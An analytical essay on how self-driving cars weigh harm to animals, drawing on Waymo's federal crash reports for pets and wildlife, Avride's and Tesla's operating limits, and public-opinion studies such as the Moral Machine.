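|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, August 2022 | dog, killed | 23 | 11:30 pm | none |
| San Francisco, May 2023 | dog, killed | 23 | 10:56 am | none |
| Phoenix area, June 2024 | apparently a cat | 35 | 4:37 am | none |
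| Phoenix, August 2024 | dog | 20 | 8:23 pm | heavy braking |
| San Francisco, August 2024 | dog | 12 | 10:36 pm | heavy braking |
| San Francisco, October 2024 | dog lying in the road | 31 | 10:12 am | none |
| Phoenix, December 2024 | dog lying in the road | 30 | 9:50 pm | none |
| Tempe, January 2025 | domestic animal | 21 | 4:53 pm | none |
| Phoenix, May 2025 | domestic animal | 20 | 9:14 am | none |
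| Paradise Valley, May 2025 | cat | 0 | 8:50 am | braking |
| Austin, September 2025 | domestic animal | – | 2:45 am | none |
| Austin, September 2025 | apparently a cat | 26 | 11:34 pm | none |
| San Francisco, October 2025 | cat (KitKat), killed | 5 | 11:40 pm | none |
| San Francisco, November 2025 | dog | 20 | 8:17 pm | none |
| Del Valle, Texas, January 2026 | raccoon | 49 | 3:02 am | slowing |
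| Los Angeles, May 2026 | domestic animal | 28 | 1:15 pm | slowing |
| Burlingame, May 2026 | deer | 48 | 1:03 am | none |
| San Francisco, June 2026 | dog | 16 | 11:18 pm | slowing, steering left |

Waymo described braking or slowing in six reports and steering in one. The twelve reports marked "None" mention neither, but the car may well have braked in some of them, since the narratives are a few sentences long and Waymo doesn't have to describe braking.

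Most of these collisions show little about whether Waymo's cars swerve for animals. Excluding the car in Paradise Valley, which had already stopped when another vehicle hit it, the median speed is 23 mph, and 13 of the 16 speeds are below 32 mph. Under the grip assumptions used earlier, steering around something takes less room than stopping only above roughly 32 mph. Below that speed, even a planner that valued a cat as highly as a child would usually brake. In at least three cases the animal made contact with the side or rear of the car, so the car was already partly past it.

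The raccoon collision comes closest to testing how much weight the car gives to harming an animal. The car was in a middle lane of a Texas freeway at three in the morning when the raccoon ran in from the left. The car slowed but hit it. If the next lane was empty, even a tiny weight on harm to the raccoon would have justified moving over. Waymo's report omits whether that lane was empty and how far away the raccoon was, so a low weight is only one of several possible explanations.

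The robotaxi needed a tow after hitting the raccoon. Robotaxis carry expensive sensors in exposed places, and *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) notes that a very minor impact can damage them and put the vehicle out of service. Robotaxi companies therefore have a financial reason, which ordinary drivers lack, to avoid hitting small animals. A vehicle whose cost function counts property damage but not harm to animals would still avoid some raccoons.

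#### KitKat

KitKat was a tabby who lived at a shop on 16th Street in San Francisco's Mission District. On the night of October 27, 2025, a Waymo car stopped at the kerb there to pick up passengers. According to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), the cat sat down in the road, partly under the car's front right corner, while they were boarding. A pedestrian crouched and reached for the cat, which moved further under the car. The pedestrian stepped back onto the pavement, and the car drove off. Its rear right tyre hit the cat at about 5 mph.

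Waymo said publicly that the cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away", according to The Independent. heise online's *Criticism of Waymo for running over a cat* contrasts this with the account of Jackie Fielder, the city supervisor who later proposed local votes on robotaxis. She said that KitKat had sat in front of the car for several seconds before it moved. Waymo's report to NHTSA is closer to her account, because it places the cat under the car before the car departed.

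The car could have waited, since there was no emergency and no trade-off between people. Ten seconds of two passengers' time is worth about 11 cents at $20 an hour, so if the planner was still tracking the cat when the car pulled away, its weight on the cat's life must have been worth less than that. It's much more likely that the system lost track of the cat once it was under the car, or never detected it there. In that case, a higher harm weight would not have saved KitKat, but a better view of the ground under the car might have, as might a rule against pulling away while someone is crouching by the bumper.

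#### Dogs in the road

Five weeks later, on November 30, a Waymo car with passengers hit a dog in the Western Addition neighbourhood. According to the brief federal narrative, the car was going north when its front right side made contact with "a domestic animal" in its lane, injuring the animal. The listed speed is 20 mph. Waymo told reporters that the dog was small and unleashed. One passenger wrote on Reddit that a human driver might not have avoided the dog either, but would have reacted differently to a bump and a car full of screaming people.

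The June 2026 report is more useful because the car steered for an animal as well as slowing. According to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a dog came out from between two parked cars on the right, and the car began to slow and moved left "to yield to the dog". The dog kept crossing and hit the front right side of the car, and its leash ended up under a tyre. The move left rules out the simplest kind of planner, which only brakes for animals. The report doesn't mention oncoming traffic, so it doesn't show how much risk the car would take when steering around a dog.

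The car also steered left, the direction the dog was heading, presumably because parked cars on the right blocked the path behind the dog. Steering left at least gave the dog, or whoever was holding the leash, a little more time.

The collisions with two dogs lying in the road in late 2024 are harder to explain. The dog in San Francisco had apparently just been hit by another vehicle, and the one in Phoenix was not moving. Waymo's cars hit them at about 30 mph. A car can brake to a stop from that speed in about 11 metres on a dry road. Another vehicle may have blocked the view until too late, or the system may have detected a low, still shape and treated it as something it could drive over. A low damage score, like the one behind Waymo's 2024 recall, would cause the second error, but neither report includes one.

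#### A cat and four vehicles

In Paradise Valley, Arizona, a Waymo car had just crossed an intersection on a green light when a cat entered its lane. The car braked to a stop and touched the cat, which ran away. An SUV then hit the back of the Waymo car. A third car stopped behind them but was involved in another collision when a fourth vehicle arrived. At least one airbag deployed and at least one vehicle was towed, but nobody reported an injury, according to Platform Aeronaut.

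Braking is usually the cautious choice, but here it moved risk from a cat to the people behind. A planner that considers only what is ahead would miss that. Waymo lists 88 front-to-rear crashes with an injury up to June 2026, nearly half of all its injury crashes. It would expect 169 from human drivers, so this is a 48 percent reduction, the smallest for any crash type in its list. Most of these crashes were presumably other drivers' mistakes, and nobody outside the company can tell how many began with a car braking for an animal.

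Waymo filed the Arizona crash as one with an SUV, so a search for animal crashes will miss it. The official count similarly misses drivers who swerve to avoid a deer and die hitting a tree. Waymo also later corrected the field to "animal" in one of the August 2024 dog reports.

### The child in Santa Monica

On the morning of January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the NTSB, the federal crash investigator, she got out of a car queued in the opposite lane and ran across the road from in front of it, past a large SUV. The Waymo car was traveling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. It braked but still hit her with its front right corner. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

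Waymo (2026) wrote that its system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car braked hard and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. None of the animal reports gives both the speed before braking and the speed at impact, so readers can't check whether Waymo's cars brake as hard for a dog as this one did for a child.

Waymo compared the outcome with a modelled human driver. NTD's *Waymo Self-Driving Car Hits Child Near School, NHTSA Launches Investigation* quotes the company as describing this driver as "a fully attentive human". The model, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), represents a driver who is sober, awake and already looking at the danger, so it is a stricter benchmark than the average driver. To judge whether its software is ready, Waymo replays a scene and calculates when such a driver would have reacted.

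How a human driver would have done depends heavily on reaction time. If Waymo's car took 0.2 seconds to start braking and then slowed at 8 m/s², it travelled about 4.7 metres while slowing from 17 mph to 6. At 17 mph a car covers that distance in 0.62 seconds. A driver who reacted in 0.4 seconds and braked equally hard would have hit the girl at about 13 mph, and one who took longer than 0.62 seconds would have hit her at 17 mph. Few people react in under half a second to a child they aren't expecting, so Waymo's car very probably did better than a good driver would have from the same position at the same speed.

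But the comparison takes the speed as given. With the same braking over the same distance, a car avoids the collision entirely if its starting speed is below

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 mph

So a car doing 15 mph when the girl appeared would have stopped just short of her. The 15 mph part of the school zone had ended 40 feet earlier, less than two seconds' drive. Five days after the crash, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) announced an investigation into whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles around it. Modelling a driver from one second before impact can't settle this, because an attentive parent might already have been driving at 10 mph.

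A further difficulty with the model is that drivers respond to animals in different ways. After a Waymo car killed a small dog in San Francisco in May 2023, the company said, in Fudzilla's account, that its system had identified the dog but could not avoid it. Fortune (2023) reports that Waymo analysed this case with NIEON too. For a child, the model needs only a reaction time, since any attentive driver brakes as hard as possible. For a dog, some drivers brake gently because of the car behind, some swerve and some do nothing. Whoever builds the model therefore has to decide how hard the modelled driver brakes for a dog, which means giving the dog a harm weight before making the comparison.

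### Safer than people, by a count that leaves out pets

There is now decent evidence on harm to people from outside Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The study compares about 50 million Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles in the same cities from 2021 to 2024, excluding motorways.

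To get that number, Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal records from all companies, which covered 977 separate incidents. They dropped incidents that happened off public roads, under manual driving or without a real crash, then read the narratives of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They concluded that 159 would or might have been reported, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

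| Area | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 |

The Austin figure is based on two crashes. Overall, the true reduction is probably between 60 and 75 percent, and injury crashes were 81 percent rarer, partly because 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo's comparison, which now covers more than five times as many miles, shows 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The two methods differ enough that their agreement on injuries is reassuring.

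IIHS was much less satisfied with the data. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its miles, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for Tesla, Zoox or Avride. The same crash may appear several times in the data. Companies black out part of nearly every crash narrative, and sometimes the whole narrative. Phrases such as "minor damage" can mean different things. Teoh and colleagues conclude that reading narratives one at a time will not work as fleets grow. They ask for monthly mileage by location, standard codes for damage and crash type, and one main record for each crash.

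The study's method does not call for data on animals, and its results contain almost none. Its list of crash types has entries for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists but none for animals. Few people call the police when a car hits a cat, so most pet collisions were probably excluded at the "reasonable person" step. The 68 percent figure measures harm to people and cars, and it would not change however many squirrels a fleet hit.

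#### No baseline for pets

A fair comparison would need the rate at which human drivers hit dogs and cats on the same streets, and nobody seems to have it. Drivers who hit a cat rarely report it. The police figures on animal crashes earlier in this report are not a substitute, because they mostly cover deer, and Waymo's fleet, which operates in cities, has reported hitting one deer.

News stories often fill the gap with an estimate that cars hit 5.4 million cats a year. The Independent credits it to a November 2022 article from Indiana University Bloomington, which repeated the estimate, but names no survey or count behind it. The figure shouldn't be used as evidence until someone finds one, and a rough calculation gives another reason for doubt. If it refers to the United States, where people drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, it means one cat hit every 590,000 miles. At that rate, human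 drivers would have hit about 460 cats over Waymo's 271 million miles. The table above has at most eight, even if every unnamed "domestic animal" was a cat.

Waymo's cars may be better than people at avoiding cats, but 57 times better is hard to believe when they are about five times better at avoiding injury crashes. The estimate for human drivers is probably too high for the streets Waymo uses, and some cats are probably missing from Waymo's reports.

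#### What never gets reported

The wording of the federal rule gives a reason to expect that some animals are missing from the records. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as an impact with another road user or with property that results, or allegedly results, in property damage, injury or death. For less serious crashes, the damage must normally exceed $1,000 unless the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved. A dog is somebody's property, so hitting one counts. California's form worked the same way in 2023, and Fortune notes that the dead dog appeared in the section for property damage. In the June 2026 report, the severity field for an injured dog reads "Property Damage. No Injured Reported."

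Because nobody owns a wild duck, a company could reasonably read the rule as not requiring a report when a car kills one and isn't damaged. The 18 reports fit that reading. Sixteen involve pets or animals that were probably pets. The other two involve the deer and the raccoon, and Waymo said it reported both because the car was towed. So the federal data probably include wild animals mainly when the collision causes damage.

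A company can report only the collisions it knows about. Waymo says that it reports all known crashes and that its sensors give it a more complete record than human drivers have. Its record is surely more complete for collisions that dent the car, but the car may not detect a squirrel under a rear tyre. Waymo learned of the cat KitKat's death only afterwards, from someone else.

Even a complete list would not show why the cars acted as they did. Each narrative gives the positions and the contact, sometimes with a phrase such as "slowed to yield". It omits how the system classified the animal, when it first detected the animal, which other trajectories it considered and how it scored them. Planners with very different harm weights could have produced the same 18 reports. An auditor would need the logs or would have to test the cars in staged encounters. Like the hospital studies, the reports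 also do not give the total number of encounters, although Waymo's cars must have recorded thousands of animals that ran out and got away.

### Keeping cars away from ducks and kittens

Companies can also reduce harm to animals by changing where and when the car may drive, without modifying the planner.

On March 31, 2026, a test car belonging to the robotaxi developer Avride killed a duck nesting beside Mueller Lake Park in Austin. Audacy's *Avride reroutes self-driving cars after killing duck near park in Austin* reports that a human safety driver was aboard. *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs* (Landymore, 2026) relays a neighbour's account that the car had run a stop sign moments before and neither slowed nor stopped afterwards. Avride, citing the vehicle's data, denied that the car ran the stop sign. In Axios' *Residents say self-driving car killed duck in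 Mueller* (2026), the company confirmed that it was investigating a "wildlife collision" and had paused testing on the roads around the lake.

By closing those roads to its cars, Avride weighed harm against cost, even if nobody there thought of it that way. Suppose, for illustration, that the detour adds a minute to 50 trips a day and that an hour of a safety driver's time costs $20. The closure then costs about $6,000 a year. If its only effect is to save one duck a year, Avride is paying $6,000 for a duck, far more than any plausible weight on ducks in a planner would allow. The closure also calms the neighbours and keeps test cars away from a park full of children and dogs. But it sends the cars down other streets, where they may encounter other animals, so the net number of animals saved may differ from the number of ducks saved.

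A company can give ducks no weight in its cost function and still consider them heavily when it chooses which streets its cars use. An outsider who studied only how Avride's cars brake and steer would miss the effect of ducks on that choice of streets.

Tesla has similarly limited the hours its robotaxis run. On October 3, 2026, Elon Musk announced that those in Austin would run until 11 pm instead of 10. He said they would not run later because Tesla was trying to avoid "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark" (Potter, *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*). Tesla's cars rely on cameras, which need light and contrast, while Waymo's also use lidar and radar.

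In Waymo's reports, nine of the 18 collisions happened between 10 pm and 6 am, eight of them after 11 pm. Night driving is probably more dangerous for animals per mile, but these counts don't prove it because Waymo doesn't publish how many of its miles fall in those hours.

Closing at night leads to more injuries among people, though, if riders travel some other way. In Austin, Waymo reports 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.25 for human drivers. If Tesla's cars were as safe as Waymo's, and human drivers took every ride they turned down, each million miles not driven would lead to about 2.7 extra injury crashes. If Tesla's cars also hit animals 20 times as often as Waymo's reports indicate, each million miles not driven would spare about one animal. Under those assumptions, the curfew would lead to more than two extra injury crashes for each animal spared, which the human-first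 rule forbids.

The assumptions may well be wrong, since some riders would stay at home and others would take a Waymo. More importantly, Tesla doesn't publish the mileage needed to tell whether its cars are as safe as Waymo's, and a camera that can't pick out a grey kitten may also miss a person in dark clothes. Potter notes that NHTSA is investigating 3.2 million Teslas over crashes in poor visibility that involved the company's driver-assistance software. If Tesla's robotaxis are worse than human drivers after 11 pm, protecting people is a stronger reason to close then than protecting kittens, the reason Musk gave.

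## What people say they want

Geisslinger and colleagues wrote that the weights in their planner should come from a social consensus. Researchers have looked for such a consensus using online dilemmas, questions about buying cars, and driving games. People say fairly consistently that humans come before animals, but how they rank a car's occupants against pedestrians depends a lot on the question.

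### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016, shows visitors crashes that a self-driving car can't avoid. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported on 39.6 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. In every dilemma the car's brakes have failed, and it will kill one of two groups of one to five characters. Visitors choose whether the car should stay on course or swerve. One group may be the car's passengers, who die if it hits a concrete barrier.

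Each session had 13 dilemmas. Two set people against dogs or cats, and ten compared groups by sex, age, fitness, social status or number of members (two dilemmas for each). The last was entirely random. The software also randomly varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was in the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This let Awad and colleagues estimate how much each feature changed a group's chance of survival, averaged over the other features.

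The difference for age was 0.49, so players spared the younger group about three times in four. Awad and colleagues name the preferences for humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and young over old as the strongest. They give no figure for species, but if it was at least as large as the difference for age, players saved the pets in no more than about a quarter of the dilemmas that offered the choice. Some of those players may have saved the pets without valuing them more, because they always let the car drive on or always penalised jaywalkers.

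We can't derive a harm weight for animals from the game. In the species dilemmas the two groups are always the same size, so a player who saves three people over three dogs might think a person counts twice as much as a dog or a million times as much. The random dilemma allows at most five pets against one person, so its answers can't show how far below 1/5 a player's weight for a pet is. The positive break-even weights calculated earlier for deer, moose and squirrels were much lower than that, from 1/100 to 1/50,000.

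Awad and colleagues also compared characters that appeared alone. Cats ranked lowest, criminals second lowest and dogs third lowest. Regulators seem unlikely to require vehicles to value a dog's life above a criminal's.

Players slightly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers, but this was the second-smallest of the nine effects. It was also the only one whose direction or rank changed when Awad and colleagues reweighted their American respondents to match the country's population. Reweighting was warranted because most of the players who described themselves were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college.

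Preferences also varied between countries. Awad and colleagues sorted the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters. The Southern cluster, mostly Latin America plus France and places with French ties, had a much weaker preference for humans over pets than the Western and Eastern clusters, though this doesn't show that anyone there favoured pets. Estimates for countries with few respondents are imprecise, because 100 people playing one session each make only 200 species choices, which leaves the measured preference uncertain by about 0.11 either way. Among individuals, more religious players were somewhat more inclined to save humans, but none of the traits in the survey reversed any preference.

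Two papers reuse this work without surveying anyone new. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats 137 countries as voters. It fits 24 moral weights to each country's Moral Machine choices and uses them to predict the country's vote on 10,000 randomly generated dilemmas. It excludes countries whose weights match less than half of their own players' choices. A coin toss would match half, so some of the remaining countries' weights may predict choices little better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives language models 10,000 similar scenarios and measures how far each model's preferences are from the 2018 human averages. Neither paper tests whether the Moral Machine results were right, so any distortion from the original sample or format carries over.

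### Approving of a car and buying it

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans, who each received 25 cents. The table shows the main result of each survey.

| People | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | Is it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 451 | Should it sacrifice the passenger to save a single pedestrian? | 23% approved, rising as the number saved grew |
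| 259 | How likely are you to buy the car, from 1 to 100, if a family member rides with you? | median 50 if it protects passengers, 19 if it minimises deaths |
| 267 | How many of 100 points do you give a car that kills its passenger to save ten? | median 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for buying one |
| 376 | Should the law require such sacrifices? | average agreement below 50 out of 100 in every version |
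| 393 | How likely are you to buy the car, with and without such a law? | median 21 with the law, 59 without |

Respondents approved of cars that would sacrifice their occupants to save more people, and were happy for others to own them, but they preferred to buy a car that would protect them. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone benefits if all cars minimise deaths, but each buyer benefits from a car that puts its occupants first. The usual remedy is a law, but most respondents opposed one. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a law could cause more deaths than it prevented if it delayed the switch to safer cars.

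Anyone who refused such a car would be making a poor choice. Suppose it halves its occupant's risk of dying on the road, and one in a hundred of the remaining deaths is a deliberate sacrifice. Someone who keeps driving an ordinary car would double their risk of dying on the road to avoid something that causes 1% of the deaths in the safer car. The survey asked respondents to picture their own death and then say whether they would buy the car, without giving them any such numbers.

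The finding probably matters less for robotaxis than for cars on sale. Waymo's passengers aren't buying a car, and they already ride without knowing how the planner would rank them against a pedestrian. Bonnefon and colleagues thought attitudes might change, since they were measuring opinion when the issue was new to the public.

The AA, a British motoring organisation, asked more than 21,000 drivers about a similar choice. More of them would risk the passenger's life when they were the passenger than when the passenger was unspecified. Only one in 20 wanted the car to hit someone else, and more than a third could not decide. This agrees with another result from Bonnefon and colleagues, whose respondents found the sacrifice less moral when they imagined a relative in the car with them than when they imagined themselves alone. People may be more willing to risk their own lives than other people's,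 at least in a questionnaire. This makes it harder to decide how much weight to give harm to occupants, because people in a family car are usually travelling with relatives.

### Risks instead of certain deaths

Real planners work with probabilities. For example, an automated car might be driving between two others, one with a single occupant and one with four, where hitting either car would kill everyone in it. In the middle of the gap, the chance of hitting each car is 1 in a million. If the automated car moves towards the car with one occupant, the chance of hitting that car rises to 2 in a million and the chance of hitting the other falls to 0.5 in a million. The total chance of a crash rises from 2 to 2.5 in a million, but expected deaths in the other two cars fall from 5 to 4 per million trips.

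Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, asked almost 11,000 people in eight countries how a car should divide such risks. The vast majority in every country considered how severe an accident would be as well as how likely it was. Answers were very similar across cultures, and the gap between what people wanted from their own cars and from other people's disappeared. The differences between countries in the Moral Machine experiment may therefore arise partly because it forced people to choose between certain deaths. But those differences concerned things like age, status and pets, which a question about spacing between cars doesn't raise.

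People are more willing to accept a one-in-a-million risk of dying to protect others than to accept certain death. An automated vehicle's planner nearly always weighs risks of roughly that small size, so people's answers about small risks are a better guide to what passengers would accept than their answers about certain death.

People also seem to like the idea of a default action. Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?* describes a study in which Björn Meder and colleagues asked people whether a car facing a collision should stay in its lane and brake, or swerve. According to the press release *To crash or swerve?* (2018), respondents generally accepted a default action. If most people want the car to brake in its lane unless it has good reason to do otherwise, they agree with the advice that safety bodies give drivers who meet a deer. They would presumably still have to decide how good the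 reason must be.

### One person against a hundred dogs

A survey has to vary the numbers to find how many animals people value as much as one person. In *Children prioritize humans over animals less than adults do* (2020), Wilks, Caviola and colleagues asked 222 American adults and 207 children aged 5 to 9 which of two sinking boats they would save. In some questions, one boat held one person and the other held 1, 2, 10 or 100 dogs or pigs. Respondents could also say that they couldn't decide.

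Given a choice between one person and one dog, 85 percent of adults chose to save the person and 8 percent the dog. With a hundred dogs, 61 percent still chose the person, so the abstract overstates the result when it says "almost all" adults did. Among children, 71 percent chose the hundred dogs, and only 35 percent chose the person even over a single dog.

For about three adults in five, a dog's life counts for less than 1/100 of a human life. If they value deer no more than dogs, that is enough to justify keeping the car in its lane when there is oncoming traffic, where the break-even weight was about 1/100. It doesn't settle the ordinary case, where the break-even weight was about 1/1,100, because no one asked them to weigh a thousand dogs against a person.

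The answers also don't show whether people follow the human-first rule or just give a dog a very small weight. Few dog owners follow the rule literally. At the average US road death rate, driving 20 miles to an emergency vet carries a roughly one in 4 million risk that somebody dies. An owner who makes that trip accepts a tiny risk to people for the sake of an animal, but might still save the stranger in the boat.

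Two further findings are reasons for caution in setting a fixed weight from these answers. Older adults favoured humans over dogs more than younger adults did, and Wilks and colleagues suspect that people learn the strong preference for humans as they grow up, so the average may shift over the decades that a rule is in force. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) reports six studies with 2,217 people, in which most put humans first even when told that the animals had equal or greater mental abilities. A planner that weighted animals by intelligence would not reproduce what most people say they want.

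### What drivers say they do

Drivers' accounts of their own behaviour are harder to reconcile with a strong preference for humans. Ramp, Wilson and Croft (2016), in *Contradiction and Complacency Shape Attitudes towards the Toll of Roads on Wildlife*, questioned 156 people who drove through a national park on the edge of Sydney. When they were about to hit an animal, 78 percent said they braked and 49 percent said they swerved. Respondents could give more than one answer, so at least a quarter reported doing both. Nine people said they did nothing. Age, driving experience and previous collisions did not predict who swerved.

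The survey was done in 2003, although the paper appeared in 2016. Its 49 percent is the figure used earlier to show how little can be concluded from the hospital data on swerving. The survey was also done in a park where large animals are rare. Of 112 carcasses researchers had found along the park's roads, two thirds were small birds and only 3 percent were deer, the only animals there likely to damage a car badly or injure anyone in it. Most of the swerving was therefore probably to avoid animals that posed little danger to the driver.

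Forty-five percent said their reaction would depend on the animal's size. That could mean they would swerve for a deer because hitting it might hurt them, or that they would swerve for a wallaby but not a sparrow because they care more about the wallaby. A programmer would need to know which reason they have, since only the second calls for giving harm to the animal its own weight.

More recent figures are lower. CollisionWeek's *Australia’s AAMI Reports More Than 24,000 Animal Collision Claims in 2025* (2026) reports a survey by the insurer AAMI in which 41 percent of drivers had hit an animal and one in five said they would swerve to avoid one. Drivers may have learned to swerve less since 2003, but Ramp and colleagues also asked what drivers did, whereas AAMI asked what they would do. Insurers and road-safety experts have also spent years telling Australians not to swerve, so some respondents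 will know which answer is expected. In recordings from instrumented American cars, about a third of drivers steered, a share between those in the two surveys.

People's answers about speed can differ widely from how they drive. In the Sydney survey, 83 percent said they drove more slowly where there were animals around. Ramp and colleagues also measured speeds on two of the park's roads. Average speeds were above the limit for most of the day, peaked in the early morning and rose again in the evening, when animals are most active. Some averages were 25 km/h over the limit. The measurements include drivers who didn't take the survey, but 83 percent of drivers can't have been slowing down.

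### Choosing with no time to think

Because what people say they would do can differ from what they do, some researchers have observed their choices in simulated collisions. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) had people steer a virtual car towards one of two obstacles. The obstacles were a random mix of objects, animals and humans, according to a summary in the conference volume *ECEM 2017* (2017). A single scale with one value for each kind of obstacle described the choices well, which gives some support for using harm weights in a cost function. However, people chose less consistently under severe time pressure.

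The same group's research compared virtual reality with written questions. *How does the method change what we measure?* reports two studies in which people made much the same moral choices in traffic dilemmas in both formats. But in *Virtual Morality*, only 10 percent of participants who answered in writing said it was acceptable to push a man off a footbridge to save others, while 63 percent of those in virtual reality pushed him. These results are compatible because people in the driving studies had to pick one of two victims in both formats, so the task hardly changed. In the footbridge study, some participants judged the act, while others had to do it or stand by and watch the consequences.

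People can also make mistakes when they act out a choice. In *Physical Presence during Moral Action in Immersive Virtual Reality*, some participants who acted in virtual reality gave "error/impulse" as their reason, but none of those who answered on paper did.

A Moral Machine player has unlimited time, knows that one group will die, and risks nothing. A driver has about 1.5 seconds, doesn't know what is beside the road, and may turn the wheel before thinking about anyone's life. These differences probably explain much of the gap between players' choices and how drivers behave around Sydney. If half of all drivers swerve, that doesn't mean half value a wallaby above the risk to their passengers. If asked a minute later, many would say they regretted swerving.

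Questionnaire answers are a closer model for a car's choices than behaviour at the wheel, because engineers set the car's weights months in advance, with time to consult and revise, and the car applies them without panic. Sütfeld and colleagues argue that ethical models for cars should match human decisions made in the same context, which would mean studying people at the wheel. But their own result on time pressure supports the comparison with questionnaires, and they present it as an argument for letting algorithms decide. Behaviour at the wheel is still useful for predicting what the human driver behind or alongside will do.

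### What dilemma surveys can and can't measure

The most damaging criticism of the Moral Machine is that it forced players to choose. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this is the only reason players seemed to want cars to favour women over men or rich over poor. In their revised format, most people wanted the car to treat human lives equally. The preference for humans over animals seems more robust. Wilks and colleagues let participants decline to choose, and few adults did so when the choice was between a person and a dog.

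*Goodness behind a wheel* points out that written dilemmas also give little context and are sensitive to wording. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios unrealistically assume the car knows for certain who is in the road and who will die. Such surveys cannot show what happens once people know the rule. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* relays an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin, in which a car must hit one of two cyclists. The one wearing a helmet is more likely to survive, but if cars always hit the helmeted cyclist, people would have less reason to wear helmets. Azim Shariff, who worked on the Moral Machine, says in the same article that nobody knows how choices in an online game translate into behaviour.

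Awad and colleagues reply that their main purpose was to learn which rules the public would accept, not to predict behavior. They argue that people won't buy automated cars, or tolerate them on the road, if they find the rules repugnant. They don't say that the majority should decide. They also point out that countries culturally closer to the United States gave answers closer to the American ones, with a correlation of 0.49, which random clicking would not produce.

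The reply works for broad rules. A company that programmed its cars to save pets before people would face outrage, and a better survey is unlikely to change that. The reply works less well for choosing between occupants and pedestrians, where the Moral Machine found a weak preference that depended on the sample. It doesn't help at all in deciding how much weight to give an animal's life.

The survey evidence also covers only the cases that people were asked about. People can be angry about the death of the cat KitKat and still think that humans come first, because no person was at risk. Most encounters with animals on city streets are like this, and sparing the animal means a short delay or a hard stop that jolts the passengers. The designers of a planner would learn more from asking riders how many seconds they would wait for a cat, or how large a chance of a bruise they would accept to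 avoid hitting a dog, than from asking them again which of two groups should die.

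## The ethical arguments over whose harm counts for more

Most people put humans before animals, but that doesn't settle how small a risk to a person should still outweigh an animal's life. Philosophers have given several answers, and two cases show how those answers differ.

In the cat case, a car is doing 25 mph on a city street, a cat is sitting 20 metres ahead, and another driver is following one second behind. If the car brakes firmly, at 4 m/s², it stops in about 16 metres. A follower who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² stops about 2 metres behind the car, so probably only a distracted driver would hit it. If, for illustration, that happens one time in 100, and one such impact in ten causes a minor injury and one in 10,000 kills somebody, then firm braking causes one minor injury for every thousand cats it saves and one death for every million. That one-in-a-million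 risk of a death is roughly the same as in 80 miles of ordinary driving.

In the deer case, a car is doing 65 mph, a deer is standing in its lane, and the next lane in the same direction is empty. By the earlier estimates, hitting the deer kills a person about once in 8,100 times. Changing lanes is assumed to kill a person once in 50,000 times.

All the main positions tell the car to change lanes for the deer. They disagree about the cat.

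### The human-first rule

Germany's ethics code contains a form of this rule, and *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* reports that the public and regulators often accept sacrificing animals in unavoidable collisions. Waymo describes a similar practice. David Margines, a product director there, told Berk (2024), in *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?*, that for large animals the company gives priority to reducing potential human injury. For chipmunks and birds, he said, its software takes into account that braking or evasive action "can be dangerous in and of itself".

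One attraction of the rule is that no family has to hear that software accepted their relative's death to save animals. The rule also stops very large numbers of small animals from outweighing a person, a problem that Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) raise in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* for views that base moral standing on sentience, the capacity to feel. If cars kill ten insects a mile, about 800 million insects die for each human road death. Insects would then account for most of the harm from driving if each insect's death counted for more than 1/800 million of a human death.

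In the deer case the rule is sensible, because changing lanes is safer for people. In the cat case, taken strictly, it forbids firm braking, because braking carries a tiny risk to people and hitting a cat carries practically none to anyone in a car. It would forbid firm braking even for a hundred kittens. Yet the rule permits someone to drive 80 miles for a pizza, which carries the same risk as the braking, because it compares harm to people only with harm to animals and property.

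Peter Singer, a philosopher known for his work on animal ethics, and the researcher Yip Fai Tse (2022) write in *AI ethics* that an ethics restricted to humans wrongly excuses "overlooking major harms inflicted on vast numbers of animals" whenever people gain even slightly.

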